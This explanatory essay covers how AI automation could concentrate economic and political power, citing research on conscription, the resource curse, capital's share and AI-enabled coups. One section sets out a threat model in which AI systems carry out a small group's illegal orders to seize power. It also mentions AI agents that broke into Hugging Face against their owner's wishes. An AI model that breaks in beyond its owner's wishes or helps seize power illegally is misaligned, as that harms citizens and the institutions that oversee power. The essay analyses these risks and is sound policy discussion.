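An alliance needs fewer resources from each member, but its members have to stay together. By Davidson's approximate figures, the United States produces 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they produce 50.5%, so losing any one of them would put the alliance below half. A member's importance also depends on more than its output. If the Netherlands allowed ASML to sell its machines to the other side, the alliance would lose one of its main ways of slowing its rivals.

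Members might also fear being the next to fall behind. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal resources, of whom 51 join together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or AI that made promises easier to enforce might prevent this. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop one region from breaking away. An alliance of democracies has no such government, and any member could elect leaders who preferred to trade with the other side.

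## From economic scale to political power

A company or country can be much richer than its rivals and still be unable to give them orders. Turning wealth into political power has always required the cooperation of other people. Rulers and owners needed workers to produce things, taxpayers to fund the government, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out decisions, and any of them could refuse.

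Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxing workers and 10% from taxing mines. A strike by a tenth of the workers costs it about 9% of its revenue, so it has good reason to offer the strikers something. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost about 1%, and the government could more easily ignore it. Soldiers who desert and officials who delay an order have influence for the same reason. Their influence depends on how hard they are to replace and whether they can act together.

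In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel describe a well-known theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise. If the theory is right, workers who lost their economic power to machines might also lose their political power.

### Mass armies and the right to vote

Armies offer a way to test this, because governments have sometimes needed millions of soldiers at once. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made such armies possible. Before railways, an army had to feed itself largely from the land it crossed, so one with millions of men would soon have starved. Napoleon's army reached about 800,000 men in 1812, or 2.7% of the French population.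 In the First World War, France mobilised over 15%. A government that wanted an army of that size had to recruit from a broad section of society.

Each extra 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with roughly 32,000 to 44,000 more troops in wartime. Great powers mobilised a smaller share of their population after they acquired cruise missiles. Onorato and colleagues attribute this decline to weapons that can strike accurately from far away. The missile result is weaker than the railway result, and it disappears if the two world wars are left out.

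The study explains the size of armies but does not test whether soldiers got anything in return. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examined whether conscription led governments to give more men the vote. They used 1,371 yearly observations of countries where some men still lacked the vote. In 47 of these, the government extended it to more social classes. The table gives the estimated chance of an extension in any one year.

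| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances stayed constant, men in a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts would have a 40% chance of gaining the vote, against 6% without conscription.

Governments might have made this concession to persuade men to fight, or because they feared that armed men would start a revolution. Fear of revolution should have produced wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars, when the soldiers came home. Ingesson and colleagues found no such pattern. Conscription also had no clear effect on votes for women, who were rarely conscripted. A bargain between governments and those who fought fits these results better. Canada made the bargain explicit in 1917, when it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

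With only 47 extensions in the data, a few wartime reforms could greatly affect the estimate. Conscripts also did not reliably protect democracy once it existed. French conscripts helped defeat an attempted coup against Charles de Gaulle by refusing to obey their officers, but Chilean conscripts helped carry out the coup of 1973. Across all countries, conscription made no difference to the risk of a coup.

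The great powers' armies have shrunk since the 1970s without a general loss of voting rights. People can therefore keep political rights after their rulers stop needing them as soldiers. This is only partly reassuring, because the same people still worked and paid taxes.

### States that no longer need taxpayers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that full automation would end this dependence as well. Most governments get their money by taxing what their people and companies produce, so they gain by building schools, roads and reliable courts. If AI did the work, governments could get their money from AI companies, and educating people would no longer bring in revenue.

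Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Governments of resource-rich countries can live off the resource and need few citizens to extract it. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, so most rich countries still depend far more on people. A steep rise in the corporate tax share would be an early sign that the argument was coming true.

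Not all the countries they discuss support such a gloomy conclusion. They cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per head a year, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway did better still, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per citizen and a government that remained democratic.

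Norway was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine, who cite this study, doubt that many countries could repeat Norway's success. Still, dozens of countries would enter full automation with elections and working courts, which few oil states had when they found oil.

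The argument assumes that governments look after people mainly because people bring in revenue. Elected governments also want votes, and they spend heavily on pensioners, who have mostly stopped working. The argument is stronger for autocracies. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats pay for welfare when they feel threatened. An autocrat guarded by machines would have less to fear from the poor than the Sultan of Oman did.

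### Small groups with obedient machines

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route to political power. A few people leading a government, an army or an AI company might use AI to seize power, because AI could replace the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need.

An illegal plan is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose it needs 100 officers and officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 13%, compared with 82% if the plan needs ten people. This rough calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality, one refusal encourages others, which makes large plots even more fragile.

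This route to political power requires only that machines can do the work of the people who could stop the plan, so it might become possible years before the economy is fully automated. It is still some way off in 2026, since even drone forces need large numbers of recruits.

Rulers who fear coups would also no longer need to weaken their own armies. Obedient machines could give a ruler both loyalty and competence, provided that nobody else could change the machines' instructions.

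This route to political power assumes that AI will obey a small group's orders even when they are illegal, and that nobody else has comparable systems or notices in time. Obedience is uncertain, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not following their owner's wishes, and developers already train models to refuse some requests. Developers could also train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would partly replace the soldier's power to refuse. But whoever trained the system could remove the refusal or make an exception for themselves. Requiring several people from different institutions to approve such changes, and outside inspectors to check them, would restore some of the protection that large numbers of people now provide.

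### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a coup or coordinated plan. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions. Each company would replace people because its rivals were doing so. Companies would then use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further replacement, which would make them richer still.

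Governments would depend more on taxes from AI profits and less on their citizens. AI could also give governments unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise against the change. A parliament might keep meeting and voting long after AI systems had taken over drafting its laws, advising its members and explaining the laws to voters.

This route assumes that institutions serve people largely because people take part in running them, and that voters would fail to stop a change they could see happening. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a slow process gives people many chances to object while they still have votes, money and jobs. But each step may look like an improvement. For example, a patient who gets a better diagnosis from AI has no reason to insist on a human doctor for the sake of democracy.

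*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for sharing the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, because building AI still takes power stations, chip factories and public permission, and people who felt they were losing influence could obstruct all of these. Obstruction would be easier early on, when companies still needed human builders and engineers.

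### Who would own the machines

Even if democracy survived full automation, a few people might own nearly everything. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but expect wealth to concentrate this way in the future.

Until now, accumulating machines has limited its own rewards. Extra hammers are worth little without hands to use them, so as owners acquired more capital, returns fell and wages rose. Robots that could do all the work would not need the hands. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when the relative cost changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2.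 In the standard model:

capital's share / labour's share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The table starts with capital receiving a third of all income.

| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ is 0.5 | Capital's share if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times | 20% | 41% |
| 10 times | 5% | 61% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 83% |

Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they expect full automation to push σ far above 1.

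Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

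High returns would also make small differences in behaviour matter more. Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another and saves 90% of its income, while the poorer family saves half. If capital earns 5% a year, the richer family will have about 26 times as much wealth as the poorer one after fifty years. If capital earns 20%, it will have more than 300 times as much.

Skilled founders of new companies can now interrupt this process by overtaking the heirs of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel point out that this would end once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that someone owned as capital. A talented person with little money could then catch up only by taking large risks with whatever they had.

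### The dispute over capital's share

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rise in capital's share of income is plausible, but that predicting a share of nearly 100% is a much stronger claim. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow without limit. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with its share at 70% or 80%.

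He adds that fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips makes the previous one obsolete. This part of the reply is less convincing, because chips become obsolete when the same money buys better ones. The amount of work machines can do may therefore keep growing even if their total value does not.

Albrecht also uses capital's share as a measure of inequality, which he admits is a big simplification. If capital's share were 80%, workers would still receive a fifth of all income, but a few families who owned most of the capital could be powerful enough to threaten democracy. His reply is therefore a stronger objection to the prediction that wages will become negligible than to the worry about concentrated ownership.

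Albrecht's critique is stronger on policy. Trammell and Patel say that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that savers who insist on a certain return after tax will invest less until they get it. If they want 5% and the tax is 50%, machines must earn 10% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, and workers earn less because they have less equipment to work with. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

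This objection weakens as automation advances, because wages cannot fall much further once they are a tiny part of income. The tax's drawback would then be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. But during a long period of partial automation, a heavy tax on capital might hurt the workers it is meant to help.

### Whether large pools of capital have an advantage

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that AI would favour large pools of capital over the same amount spread among many owners. Anyone can copy information cheaply, and AI makes it easier for everyone to extract value from public information. If a hundred investors can see the same opportunity, the one with enough money to act on it gets the profit. Owners might then combine their money and let a few people or AI systems decide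 how to use it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li call the extreme result a "capital singularity".

They argue this but do not test it, and they acknowledge that it has been an open question when small funds do better than large ones. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could hire better managers and had access to more investments. AI might narrow that gap by giving small investors good advice, but it would not let them into private deals that accept only large sums. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

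Pooling capital concentrates control more than ownership. If ten million people each put $10,000 into a fund, it has $100 billion and ten million owners, but one manager may cast all the fund's votes at company meetings. Widely held shares would spread the income from an automated economy, which is important, but would give shareholders little say in how the companies behaved.

Vincent and colleagues suggest that journalists, researchers and others who produce information should bargain together with AI companies and withhold their work if the terms are poor. This would be a new kind of strike. Governments might have to change competition law to allow it, since an agreement among producers can look like a cartel. It would also work only while AI companies needed new information from people.

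### What governments can do to AI companies

In 2026 governments have considerable power over AI companies, because the companies need chips, electricity and buildings in particular places. The American licensing rule of November 2026, for example, may slow Chinese developers such as Moonshot however much they are willing to pay for rented chips. Enforcing such a rule does not require a large workforce, so automation would not obviously weaken it.

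But the United States aimed this rule at foreign competitors. Restraining its own companies would be harder, because the country would lose some of the revenue and military advantage they bring. A government that depended on one AI company for most of its tax revenue, or for running its army, would find it hard to threaten that company.

Taxation has a similar weakness. A company cannot move a data centre it has already built, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel point out that high returns would make capital shift between countries much faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100%, that takes about seven months. Other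 countries can now punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted enough automated factories might outgrow them.

A tax on land avoids this problem, because nobody can move land abroad. It could not raise much at first, since land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

Competition law can divide a company that controls too much of a market. This restores rivalry but does not make ownership more equal, because a person who held 20% of the original company may then own 20% of each of its ten successors. Breaking up a company also takes time. If an AI company doubled its capacity every year, it would be 32 times as large by the end of a five-year court case.

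Weaker countries can also combine against a stronger one. Suppose a leading country has resources of 4 and three others have 2 each. If m is 2 in the contest function, one of the three has a 20% chance against the leader, while all three together have 69%. Their chance falls to 50% if poor coordination wastes a third of their resources, or if the leader persuades one of them to stay out. An alliance can therefore help weaker countries defend themselves, but the leader may spend less by paying one member to stay neutral than by outgrowing all three.

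### When the checks are automated too

A tax authority with AI inspectors could examine every company's accounts, and a competition regulator could monitor every price. Automation might therefore make governments better at controlling large companies. Citizens would not necessarily gain, because they also need some way to control the government.

Elections work partly because a president who loses expects officials and soldiers to stop obeying if he or she refuses to leave. Courts depend on the same expectation, since judges have no troops of their own. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, the outcome of a disputed election or an unwelcome judgment would depend on whose orders the machines followed. A constitution could require them to obey the courts, but someone would have to check that their software did so.

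Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if people were no longer needed for production, because power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread. That ability is a poor substitute for the power to refuse to work. A strike usually leaves the factory standing and stops when the strikers get what they want, while a threat of destruction endangers everyone and gives the government a reason to watch its citizens more closely.

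They are more persuasive about redistribution. To encourage work and enterprise, governments now let people keep much of what they earn. If machines supplied both, a democratic government could share income far more equally without discouraging anyone from working. Voters would need to decide on this while they could still enforce it, as Norway's voters did when the oil money arrived.
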